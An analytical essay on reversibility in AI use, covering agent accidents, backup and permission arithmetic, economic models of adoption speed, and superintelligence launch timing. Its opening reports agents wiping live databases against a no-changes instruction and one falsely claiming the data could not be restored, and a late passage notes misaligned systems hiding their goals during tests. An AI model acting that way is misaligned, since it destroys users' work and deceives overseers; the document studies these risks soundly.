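The best-known accident happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was trying out Replit's coding agent and posting about it online. After more than a week of work, he told the agent to make no further changes without permission. It then ran commands that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

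When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted that it had ignored the instruction and said it had panicked. It also told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried the rollback feature anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also began work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing any code.

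The agent was therefore wrong about reversibility as well as permission. If Lemkin had believed the agent, a recoverable loss might have become permanent. The agent's reference to panic is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for its behaviour without access to the real cause.

Similar accidents continued with more capable models, and in some of them the backups failed too. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Claude Opus 5 deleted a live database it had mistaken for a test copy, and backups recovered only part of the data. An agent may know that deletion is permanent and still go ahead because it is wrong about what it is deleting. In another case, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent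 with access to a production server reportedly erased months of editing.

These accidents happen so fast that it is hard for anyone to step in. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a case in which Claude Code allegedly removed more than 460 files a second.

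Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. The bigger limitation is that such counts leave out tasks agents finished safely, so they can't show how often agents destroy something or whether newer models do it less.

### What developers tell their agents

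In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to take special care over potentially destructive actions, reasoning that pausing for a person's confirmation is usually most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. Because waiting can waste a lot of time, Anthropic also encourages Claude to look for ways to keep working in the meantime, for instance by making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. In a similar document, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells agents that are unsure what a user wants to err on the side of caution and limit the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

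Both documents would support moving the files instead of deleting them. Neither gives an agent a way to estimate the probability that the user needs the files, and the right choice depends heavily on that estimate.

Developers also train for this directly. OpenAI's safety training for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex aimed specifically to prevent data-destructive actions. But the problem persisted in later models. Vaughan (2026) notes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that OpenAI classed unauthorised destructive actions as a serious form of misalignment in its June 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks. By late July, one user had reported that the model wiped nearly every file on a computer during a cleanup. Another had lost a live database after the model ran, without being asked, what it called "destructive integration tests".

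### Making actions reversible

Engineers can't rely on agents to foresee every loss, so they try to make more of the agents' actions reversible. The simplest way is to take a snapshot (a copy of the data at that moment) before the agent starts work.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of ruining a database worth 1,000. Without a backup, the expected loss is 10. Now suppose the company makes a daily backup that it can restore 95% of the time, and a successful restoration costs 10 in lost time and recent data. The expected loss falls to

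0.01 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000) = 0.60.

Most of the remaining expected loss comes from the 5% of cases in which the backup fails. Hourly backups that cut the cost of restoration from 10 to 2 would lower the expected loss only to 0.52. Testing the backups until they work 99% of the time would lower it to 0.20. These figures assume that the agent can't access the backups. If the same command deletes the database and its copies, the expected loss returns to 10.

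A staged change lets people see the result before it takes effect. The agent works on a copy, and a person or an automatic test compares the copy with the original before anything replaces it. Many databases offer something similar on a smaller scale, letting a program make a group of changes and cancel them all before the final command. Both methods put the learning before the irreversible step, as the ecologists' survey does for the planner at the canyon. Staging works only if the agent is actually working on the copy, so Replit's decision to separate development and production databases was sensible.

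With delayed execution, the system accepts a command but waits before making it final. How long it should wait depends on how quickly people notice mistakes. If a user who needs a deleted file has a 10% chance each day of noticing that it is missing, 48% of mistakes will still be unnoticed after a week and 4% after 30 days. In the earlier file example, moving the files was better than asking only if no more than about 3% of mistakes went unnoticed, which would require a wait of about 34 days.

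Snapshots don't help with emails or payments, because the sender can't control the recipient's memory or bank account. A short delay before sending still helps, and so does limiting what the agent may do alone. An agent that can only draft emails, or pay no more than $50 without approval, can still make mistakes, but its owner has limited their size in advance.

Limited permissions also protect against an agent's mistakes about its situation. An agent with read-only access to the live database can't wipe it, even if it confidently mistakes it for a test copy. But somebody else then has to make the legitimate changes. Confirmation prompts let the agent make them with a person's approval, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

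Every reported GPT-5.6 deletion happened in full-access mode, rather than behind the sandbox or the settings that require approval. Vaughan cites this as evidence for permissions, but it is weaker than it looks because nobody knows how much work users did in each mode. If 90% of it was in full-access mode, three independent reports would all come from that mode 73% of the time, even if the restrictions made no difference. A better argument for a sandbox is that the operating system blocks changes to files outside it, however the agent has classified them, unless the agent finds a way around the sandbox.

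## How fast to adopt AI while its harms are still being discovered

Governments and firms have to decide how quickly to bring AI into school systems and labour markets before they know what harm it might do. Unlike a database with a backup, these systems can't be restored to an earlier state. Waiting for better information makes sense only if waiting produces it, so the right speed of adoption depends on where the information comes from.

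### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Arrow and Fisher assumed learning by waiting, in which information arrives with time, whatever the planner does. AI also involves learning by doing, the case that Freeman raised, in which people discover a technology's effects only by using it. A developer can test in private whether a model helps people break into computers. But finding out how ten years with an AI tutor affects children's writing requires many children to use one for ten years.

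Suppose an AI tutor brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 28% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each period, which nobody can see at first. Using it has an expected value of 1 − 0.28 × 4 = −0.12 per period, so schools that will never learn more should leave it alone. If they can learn, and β is 0.9, the best plan depends on how:

- If researchers will settle the question by the second period anyway, schools should wait, and adopt the tutor only if it proves safe. This is worth 0.9 × 0.72 × 1 = 0.648.
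- If the only way to find out is to use the tutor in every school, waiting is worth nothing. Adopting it everywhere loses 0.12 in the first period and gains 0.648 in the second, for a total of 0.528.
- If a trial in 5% of schools would reveal just as much, the trial loses only 0.006 and the plan is worth 0.642.

### Gradual adoption across many sectors

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how fast a technology like AI should spread if people learn by waiting. Their model economy has many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster will strike at an unknown date, and the technology will do damage every year from then on in the sectors still using it. Some sectors will be able to switch back to the old technology, but others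 will not.

Before any disaster, a sector should adopt the new technology if

G > μ × λ × η × S.

- G is the extra output that the new technology brings this year.
- μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous.
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster strikes if it is.
- η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.
- S is the present value of what a stuck sector loses: the output it could have had from the old technology, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

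As years pass without a disaster, μ falls, because a dangerous technology would probably have caused one by now. G rises as the new technology's advantage grows. Sectors therefore adopt one after another, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. If they all adopted at once, a disaster could trap a large part of the economy. As in the canyon example, this caution doesn't depend on risk aversion.

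For illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also count lesser harms. They set λ at 5% a year, η at 50%, and the discount rate at 4%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old and new technologies start out equally productive, but the old one's productivity grows by 2% a year and the new one's by 2.6%.

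In a sector where the damage would be three times output, the new technology produces 1 for every 0.94 from the old one after ten years, so G is 0.06. By then μ is 13.2% and S is 190, so the expected loss is 0.132 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 190 = 0.63, about ten times the gain. After 35 years, μ has fallen to about 4%, and the gain and the expected loss are both about 0.19, so the sector should adopt.

The next table applies the formula to the whole economy, and adds a technology that grows by 3.8% a year.

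| Years without a disaster | Sectors that should have adopted, if growth is 2.6% | If growth is 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Adoption speeds up because the damage a sector can accept is roughly inversely proportional to μ. When μ falls from 8% to 4%, the acceptable damage about doubles, and the next halving, to 2%, raises it by about twice as much as the first did. This depends on sectors differing in how much damage they risk. If they differ only in how much they gain from the new technology, learning tends to make adoption slow down.

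The long initial delay comes partly from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. If it started out 20% better and then grew by 2.6% a year, adoption would begin after about 3 years instead of 18 and finish after about 36 instead of 43.

### When faster progress calls for slower adoption

Adoption of the faster-growing technology in the table starts slightly earlier but takes about 16 years longer to reach every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the slower spread. They assume that damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, since a more capable system does more harm when misused. And when most of a technology's benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them.

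The first effect is very large in the example. A stuck sector that does damage worth three times its output causes a net loss of twice its output every year. If the technology grows by 2.6% a year, the present value of that loss is 2/(0.04 − 0.026) = 143 times this year's output. At 3.8% growth, it is 2/(0.04 − 0.038) = 1,000 times.

These figures are so far apart because 3.8% is very close to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 5% instead of 4%, the same formula reverses the ranking, so the faster technology should reach every sector in about 32 years and the slower one in about 36. The case for adopting the faster technology more slowly also requires the damage to be larger than the sector's output. In sectors where the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that faster growth is also a reason to adopt sooner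 if the damage stays fixed as the technology grows.

Faster AI progress could be a reason to adopt AI more slowly. This is most plausible for harms that grow with capability, such as cyberattacks. But a poorly designed AI system for sorting job applications might do about the same damage however capable the next generation of models is.

### Why firms adopt too soon

Firms follow the same rule as the planner but leave out damage that falls on other people. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a firm bears only the square root of the damage. If a disaster would do damage equal to four times a sector's output, firms in that sector count only twice its output. With 2.6% growth, the planner would want them to wait about 40 years, but they adopt after about 29.

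A tax on using the technology can correct this. The tax on that sector would have to be about 20% of output in year 29, falling to about 12% by year 40. But a regulator who must tax every sector at the same rate can't change the order in which they adopt. For instance, flooding social media with AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, so they would be among the first to adopt when they should be among the last.

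Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox for such cases. Sectors where the possible damage is low may adopt the technology freely, and the others may not use it until a set date. The regulator still needs a rough idea of which sectors are dangerous. The European Union's AI Act draws a similar distinction by putting stricter rules on uses such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

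### What changes if the harms show up only in use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replies that this case for delay depends on people learning about harms by waiting. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the date of the disaster doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology, so people would discover the danger even if nobody used it. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with a model in which people discover harms only by using the technology.

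There are two periods. Society chooses what share x of possible uses to allow in the first. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period is also x. If adoption is reversible, full adoption is worth

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b,

where b is the benefit, d the damage and μ the chance of harm. With the AI tutor's numbers, this is the 0.528 calculated earlier. The next table gives the best level of first-period adoption for the tutor (b = 1, d = 4, β = 0.9), and for an otherwise identical tutor with a 20% chance of harm. A laboratory, if there is one, is certain to detect the harm.

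| How people learn | 20% chance of harm | 28% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | 100% | 0% |
| By waiting, adoption reversible | 100% | 0% |
| By waiting, adoption irreversible | 0% | 0% |
| By doing, adoption reversible | 100% | 100% |
| By doing, adoption irreversible | 69% | 42% |

When adoption is reversible, learning by waiting has no effect on how much to adopt today, as with a dam that costs nothing to remove. With learning by doing, even a pessimistic planner may adopt everywhere, because that is the fastest way to find out whether AI is harmful. When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing leads an optimistic planner to adopt less and a pessimistic one to adopt more. Both adopt enough to have a good chance of detecting harm but hold back the rest, because full adoption would reveal the harm only when nobody could do anything about it.

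In Gans's model, a trial of the tutor would have to cover at least about 17% of schools to be worth running. If the tutor is harmful, a trial in 5% of schools would detect the harm only 5% of the time, so finding no harm would lower the estimated chance of harm only from 28% to 27%. That is still too high for schools to adopt the tutor, so the trial would waste money.

Whether this is realistic depends on the harm. If the tutor damages each child's learning separately, a careful comparison of a few hundred schools could detect the damage. A small trial is less useful when the harm comes from everyone using the same system, as with effects on the job market or public debate. Gans similarly argues that laboratories can measure a new social media algorithm's direct effects but not how society will change once everyone uses it.

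Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also accept that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which harms matter. Tests can reveal hacking ability, which favours delay. But slow changes in how people learn and work show up in use, and that is a reason to try the technology somewhere. Neither approach helps if the first clear sign of harm is a catastrophe that kills everyone.

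### A speed limit for both kinds of learning

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society. Information about which it is can arrive as the scale increases, as time passes, or through a combination of the two, as when a side effect appears only some years after many people have started using a product. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks, because it bears less of the harm or receives more of the gain.

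Koh and Sanguanmoo find that no tax, subsidy, fixed limit or mixture of these gives the regulator a better worst-case guarantee than an adaptive speed limit. To set one, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology in each period if it were in charge and had only its own information. That scale becomes the firm's maximum for the period. The firm pays no tax below the limit, and the regulator moves the limit as it learns more.

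The proof compares the outcome under the speed limit with the regulator's own plan. No policy can guarantee a better outcome than that plan, because the firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't, in which case no policy can do better. A firm that always goes as fast as the limit allows carries out the plan exactly. A firm that goes more slowly must have a reason, such as bad test results. Since the firm tolerates more risk than society, anything worrying enough to slow it down would also have slowed a regulator who knew about it. Society therefore does at least as well as under the plan.

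Within those assumptions, "worst case" covers everything the firm might learn and every preference it might have, but not mistakes by the regulator. The guarantee is an average based on the regulator's estimates of how likely the technology is to be bad and how much harm it would do, so a regulator who gets these wrong will set the wrong limit. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the limit.

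*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an earlier paper that considers only learning by doing, explains why a hard limit is safer than a tax. Suppose a technology brings a gain of 1 if it is safe and costs society 4 if it is harmful, of which the firm bears 2. If the chance of harm is 35%, the firm expects to lose 0.05 and drops the project. Now suppose the firm can run a test that catches one in five harmful technologies. If the technology passes, the chance of harm falls to 30%, which is low enough for the firm to go ahead but still far too high for society. Even including the cases in which the test stops the project, society expects to lose 0.47, compared with nothing if the firm had never run the test.

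Good news may make a firm just confident enough to pay a given tax and continue, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". A hard limit prevents this, but it also holds back a firm with excellent private evidence of safety. Regulators who trust firms' evidence may find that drawback too great.

The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 also appealed to learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider it premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by mid-2026 and building them had taught people a lot. What people learned is a stronger reason than the absence of harm. On Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, three years without a disaster would happen 97% of the time, and would lower the chance that AI is dangerous only from 20% to just under 18%.

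### Piloting early and committing late

An individual firm can also run a pilot before it commits. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, compares three choices for a firm that expects AI to improve but doesn't know by how much. The firm can deploy a full system now, run a limited pilot and decide next period, or wait.

Full deployment costs 2, which the firm can't recover. The payoff in each period is the firm's skill at using AI, which starts at 0.8, multiplied by the AI's quality, which starts at 1. Deploying raises skill to 1.0. A pilot costs 0.12, earns nothing directly and raises skill to 1.2. A firm that deploys now is partly tied to today's system, so it captures only a share of later improvements. If quality rises to 1.8 on average and the firm captures 20% of the improvement, the quality it gets is 1.16. With a discount factor of 0.95, deploying now is worth 0.8 − 2 + 0.95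 × 1.0 × 1.16 = −0.098.

| Expected quality next period | Share of improvement captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

When expected quality is 1.8, a pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than about 0.22, but deploying at once is the best option if the firm can capture at least 48% of the improvement. If expected quality rises to 2.4, the firm needs to capture 73% for immediate deployment to be best. Faster progress is therefore again a reason to delay a full commitment, but the risk in Tewari's model is being stuck with outdated technology, rather than with harmful technology as in Acemoglu and Lensman's.

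The results depend on the assumption that the firm learns more from the pilot than from full deployment. If both raised the firm's skill to 1.0, the pilot would lose much of its appeal. Tewari says a pilot is worth little if it teaches staff only how one model behaves and, like Adner and Levinthal, stresses the need to decide in advance what would end the project. The numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI. The analysis also leaves out harm to anyone outside the firm, so a pilot that makes sense for a company may still be too risky for its customers.

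### How reversible AI adoption is

Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that half of sectors would be stuck is a guess, and how fast to adopt depends heavily on it. If only a tenth would be stuck, the technology growing by 2.6% should reach every sector in about 22 years instead of 43.

Some AI adoption is easy to reverse. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off or restrict who uses it. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can keep a copy, and nobody can recall every copy. Koh and Sanguanmoo include released weights among their reasons for treating technology as irreversible, along with the fact that people can't unlearn how to build something and the difficulty of leaving a technology that everyone else is using.

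Some obstacles to abandoning AI build up gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in the working-paper version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even if it becomes clear that they harm learning. A school can block a website, but it can't easily control what pupils do at home, and teachers may already have redesigned their homework and exams.

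Workplaces could have a similar problem with lost skills. Suppose a hospital lets AI read its scans, and its radiologists stop practising or leave. The hospital can cancel the software in a day, but training replacements takes years, and if every hospital has done the same, there may be nobody left to train them. An organisation that has changed its procedures, contracts and staffing around AI also has to pay to change them back. So a system that is reversible in its first year may be practically irreversible by its tenth, like the dams whose reservoirs fill with sediment.

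These obstacles are partly a matter of choice. The hospital could have its radiologists read a sample of scans without AI, which would keep them in practice and reveal the software's errors. Tewari's firm can pay for a system that lets it change models cheaply. On a larger scale, Gans recommends funding several different approaches to AI, so that there is an alternative if the leading one proves harmful. Nuclear power is a warning, because military needs shaped the early choice of reactor designs, and the industry then found it hard to move to others that might have been safer or more efficient.

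### The case that deferral adds to the risk

All these models assume that people who wait lose only the benefits they miss in the meantime. David Mussington, a former US cybersecurity official, disputes this for organisations that run critical infrastructure. SC Media's *The deferral trap* summarises his argument that attackers adopt AI as soon as it is useful, so defenders who wait fall further behind. He also argues that staff learn to supervise AI by using it, so an organisation that waits for expertise before adopting may never get any, and that while it waits, others write the standards it will later have to follow.

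Mussington proposes "governed adoption" rather than a rush to adopt AI. People would make the consequential decisions, every claim in an AI system's output would be traceable to its source, and independent records would survive changes of staff and software.

In the tutor example, waiting for researchers was better than adopting everywhere by 0.12, so a loss from delay greater than that would make adopting everywhere the better choice. But SC Media's summary doesn't include measurements of how quickly that loss grows, so it shows that delay can be dangerous but not how much delay is too much. The argument against waiting is strongest for defensive uses that are easy to stop. For example, a water company can use AI to look for weaknesses in its network without letting AI control the pumps.

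### Staged release and adaptive rules in practice

In April 2026, Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes how the company published a 244-page report on the model but gave access only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let defenders fix their software before attackers had anything similar. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

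This was learning by waiting, since Anthropic found the danger in its own tests. The delay also gave defenders time to reduce the harm, which Koh and Sanguanmoo treat as a second reason for a speed limit. But nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had released the model in April, so we can't tell from this episode how much the two months helped. The delay was also voluntary, and a developer with less to lose from an attack might not have waited.

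Drug regulators have long used staged trials. A new medicine goes to a small group first and to larger groups only if the early results are good, so the number of people at risk grows with the evidence. By 2020, financial regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up some form of regulatory sandbox, where firms can try new products under supervision and within limits. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required every member state to have one for AI by August 2026. This wide adoption is not evidence that sandboxes prevent harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo, who favour such policies, say that surprisingly little is known about them in theory or practice.

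*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive rules as the default for new technologies, with regular reviews as information comes in. It also warns that companies may find ways around a rule. A limit on the number of users, for example, gives a developer a reason to release the same model under several names.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that the regulator first decide whether an AI system can go straight to the public or must be tested in a sandbox. After the test, the regulator either approves the system or withdraws it. They show that this procedure achieves the best outcome for society in their model. Taxes can't achieve it because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each developer believes. The procedure depends on being able to withdraw the system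 after the test, so the sandbox has to be small and short enough that nobody comes to rely on the system.

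## When to launch superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If it escaped human control, it could stop anyone from switching it off, so its developers may be unable to withdraw a system that fails its test. They may have only one chance to launch it safely, so they have to decide how long to prepare.

### Two reasons to delay

Delaying launch can help by allowing time for safety work, which makes the system less dangerous, and for tests, which reveal how dangerous it is. Only the tests have quasi-option value (QOV), because only they can give developers a reason to change their plans.

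A hypothetical example shows the difference between the two. Suppose a finished system is equally likely to be sound or to have a flaw that gives it a 40% chance of killing everyone. A safe launch today is worth 100, a catastrophe 0, and never launching 3. Developers can repair any flaw, but in each year of delay, 2.5% of the people who would have benefited die of other causes.

| Time needed for repairs | Launch at once | Repair without testing | Test, and repair only if flawed |
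|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 80 | 88 | 94 |
| 10 years | 80 | 78 | 89 |
| Repair is impossible | 80 | – | 80 |

If repairs take five years, developers should make them even without a test. The gain of 8 is like the gain from waiting for a factory that is certain to get cheaper, and isn't QOV. A free and reliable test adds another 6, which is QOV. If repairs take ten years, making them without a test is worse than launching at once, but the test is worth 9. If nobody can repair the flaw, the test is worth nothing, because developers would launch even a flawed system, since a 60% chance of success is worth far more than the 3 from never launching.

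### The risk worth accepting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when a launch would be best for people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure fatal diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

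The simplest version of the model compares launching now with never launching. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. If these stay constant, life expectancy is 1/m₀ or 1/m₁. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it offers an expected (1 − x)q₁/m₁ of quality-adjusted life, against q₀/m₀ without it. Launching is better for people now alive if

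x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀).

Bostrom sets remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years, roughly the global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. He sets it at 1,400 years after a successful launch, assuming people would then die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. If life is no better than before, launching raises life expectancy as long as the probability that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

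This figure depends mostly on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Launching at a risk just below the threshold is barely better than never launching, and it may be much worse than launching later.

### How long to wait for safer systems

In the next version, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed fraction g each year. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, and let r = −ln(1 − g), so that the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt). The delay that maximises life expectancy is

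t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Put another way, developers should launch as soon as the risk is no higher than (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is | Delay if it starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
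| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The paper's own table gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but its formula gives 31.4.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Launching at once gives people now alive a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting 9.4 years raises it to about 910. About 21% of those people die before the launch, but the chance of success rises from 50% to 81%. By then, another year of safety work would add about two percentage points to the chance of success, and the deaths during that year would cancel the gain.

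The case for launching early is stronger when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon finished. The longest delays come when the risk is high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for.

Other assumptions can greatly change the answer when progress is slow. Bostrom adds a 3% discount rate, then a doubling of quality of life after launch, then mild risk aversion.

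| Assumptions, with a 50% initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Also, life becomes twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Also, people are averse to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting favours delay in the second row because it reduces the value of the distant centuries of life that a launch might add. But if life after launch would be good enough, discounting favours an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

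The assumed death rate also overstates the harm of a short wait. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years implies a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Using 0.75% instead raises the best delay in the example from 9.4 years to about 20. A realistic answer lies between the two, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older.

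### A short pause once the system exists

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, which we are in now, nobody can launch a superintelligence, and researchers can study only weaker systems. The second begins when developers have a system they could launch. Safety work then speeds up because researchers can study that system and use it to help with the work, but progress slows again as they solve the easier problems.

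In the scenarios below, the risk falls by 10% a year until the system exists. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% for one year, 10% for five years and 2% after that. These scenarios include discounting, a better life after launch and risk aversion.

| Risk of launching today, if that were possible | Best pause if the system exists now | If it is 5 years away | If it is 20 years away |
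|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years | 3.6 months | None |
| 50% | 4.1 years | 1.3 years | 3.6 months |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 3.6 months |

Many of the best pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows. Under his assumptions, the first 1.3 years remove almost half the risk, and the next five years remove about 41% of what is left. The case for a short pause therefore depends on a guess about how safety research will go once the system exists, and there is no evidence yet to test that guess.

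If developers can also shorten the first phase, doing so is often best. When a system is five years away and the risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, so the launch comes 3.7 years earlier than it otherwise would. Bostrom summarises this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

### What safety tests add

The version with tests drops the assumption that developers know how dangerous the system is. They know only that its initial risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. They test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with risk r fails each test with probability r, so a safe system nearly always passes and a very dangerous one usually fails.

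The average risk is 50% at the start and 40% by the first test. Under Bayes' rule, a pass lowers developers' estimate to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. One test can't distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%, but a run of failures is strong evidence of danger.

The solution is a policy under which developers launch early if the system passes several tests and continue the safety work if it fails several. In one scenario where the system already exists, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true risk was 1% and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Any date fixed in advance would be too late for the low-risk system or too early for the high-risk one.

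*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares this policy with the best fixed pause for developers who start with the same uncertainty.

| Scenario | Average wait, without and with tests | Risk at launch, without and with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| System exists now, later progress 5% a year | 3.9 and 5.1 years | 22.9% and 20.6% | 3.6% |
| System exists now, later progress 10% a year | 6.3 and 4.2 years | 15.4% and 16.9% | 3.0% |
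| System is 5 years away, progress 10% a year | 1.5 and 3.0 years | 15.1% and 11.5% | 1.7% |
| System is 20 years away, progress 10% a year | 0.30 and 0.25 years | 4.2% and 4.2% | 0.1% |

In the second row, testing slightly raises the average risk at launch, but developers still do better because they wait about two years less. The last column gives both the value of information and the QOV when the system first exists, because developers would pause then with or without tests.

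The gains are small partly because the tests are rare and crude, as Bostrom points out. Real tests could also show researchers what to fix. But the model may overstate what tests reveal. Haggstrom warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence may be able to hide that its goals conflict with what people want. If every system could recognise a test and behave well during it, a pass would leave the estimated risk at 40%. Tests also have no value if developers would launch whatever the results.

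### What different planners maximise

Bostrom maximises the expected lives of existing people, so the main cost of waiting is that they die. In Damon Binder's 2021 model, the planner maximises the chance that humanity survives, and the cost of waiting is that something else, such as a war or an engineered disease, might end humanity first. If this background hazard is a constant λ a year, the planner should launch when the risk has fallen to

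λ/(λ + r).

Suppose λ is 0.1% and the risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Binder's planner waits about 38 years, until the risk is 0.9%, which gives humanity a 95% chance of survival. Given the same facts, the planner in Bostrom's model launches after 9.4 years, which gives humanity only an 81% chance. But the longer wait lowers the life expectancy of people now alive from about 910 years to 565.

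The economist Chad Jones (2024) studied a planner who maximises total welfare by choosing how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth. The AI carries the same extinction risk every year, and stopping it early gives up growth. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. Ignoring discounting, the planner should stop the AI when that multiple reaches ten, because the 1% risk to life then outweighs or equals the benefit of 10% more consumption. With a relative risk aversion of 1, this takes 40 years and the total risk of extinction is 33%. With a relative risk aversion of 2, it takes about 4.5 years and the total risk is 4%. The second planner stops sooner because extra consumption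 loses value faster as people get richer, while a catastrophe would still kill them. If the AI also helps people live longer, the planner should accept much more risk, because extra years of life don't lose value in the same way.

*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model by letting the planner pause for safety work. Houlden later found an error in the code for choosing the best pause. In the corrected version, pausing is best in some cases.

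### Objections and replies

The most common objection to Bostrom is that his answer depends largely on leaving out future people. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people is not necessarily correct, but might be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He originally planned to analyse future generations too, but dropped this because the paper was already so long.

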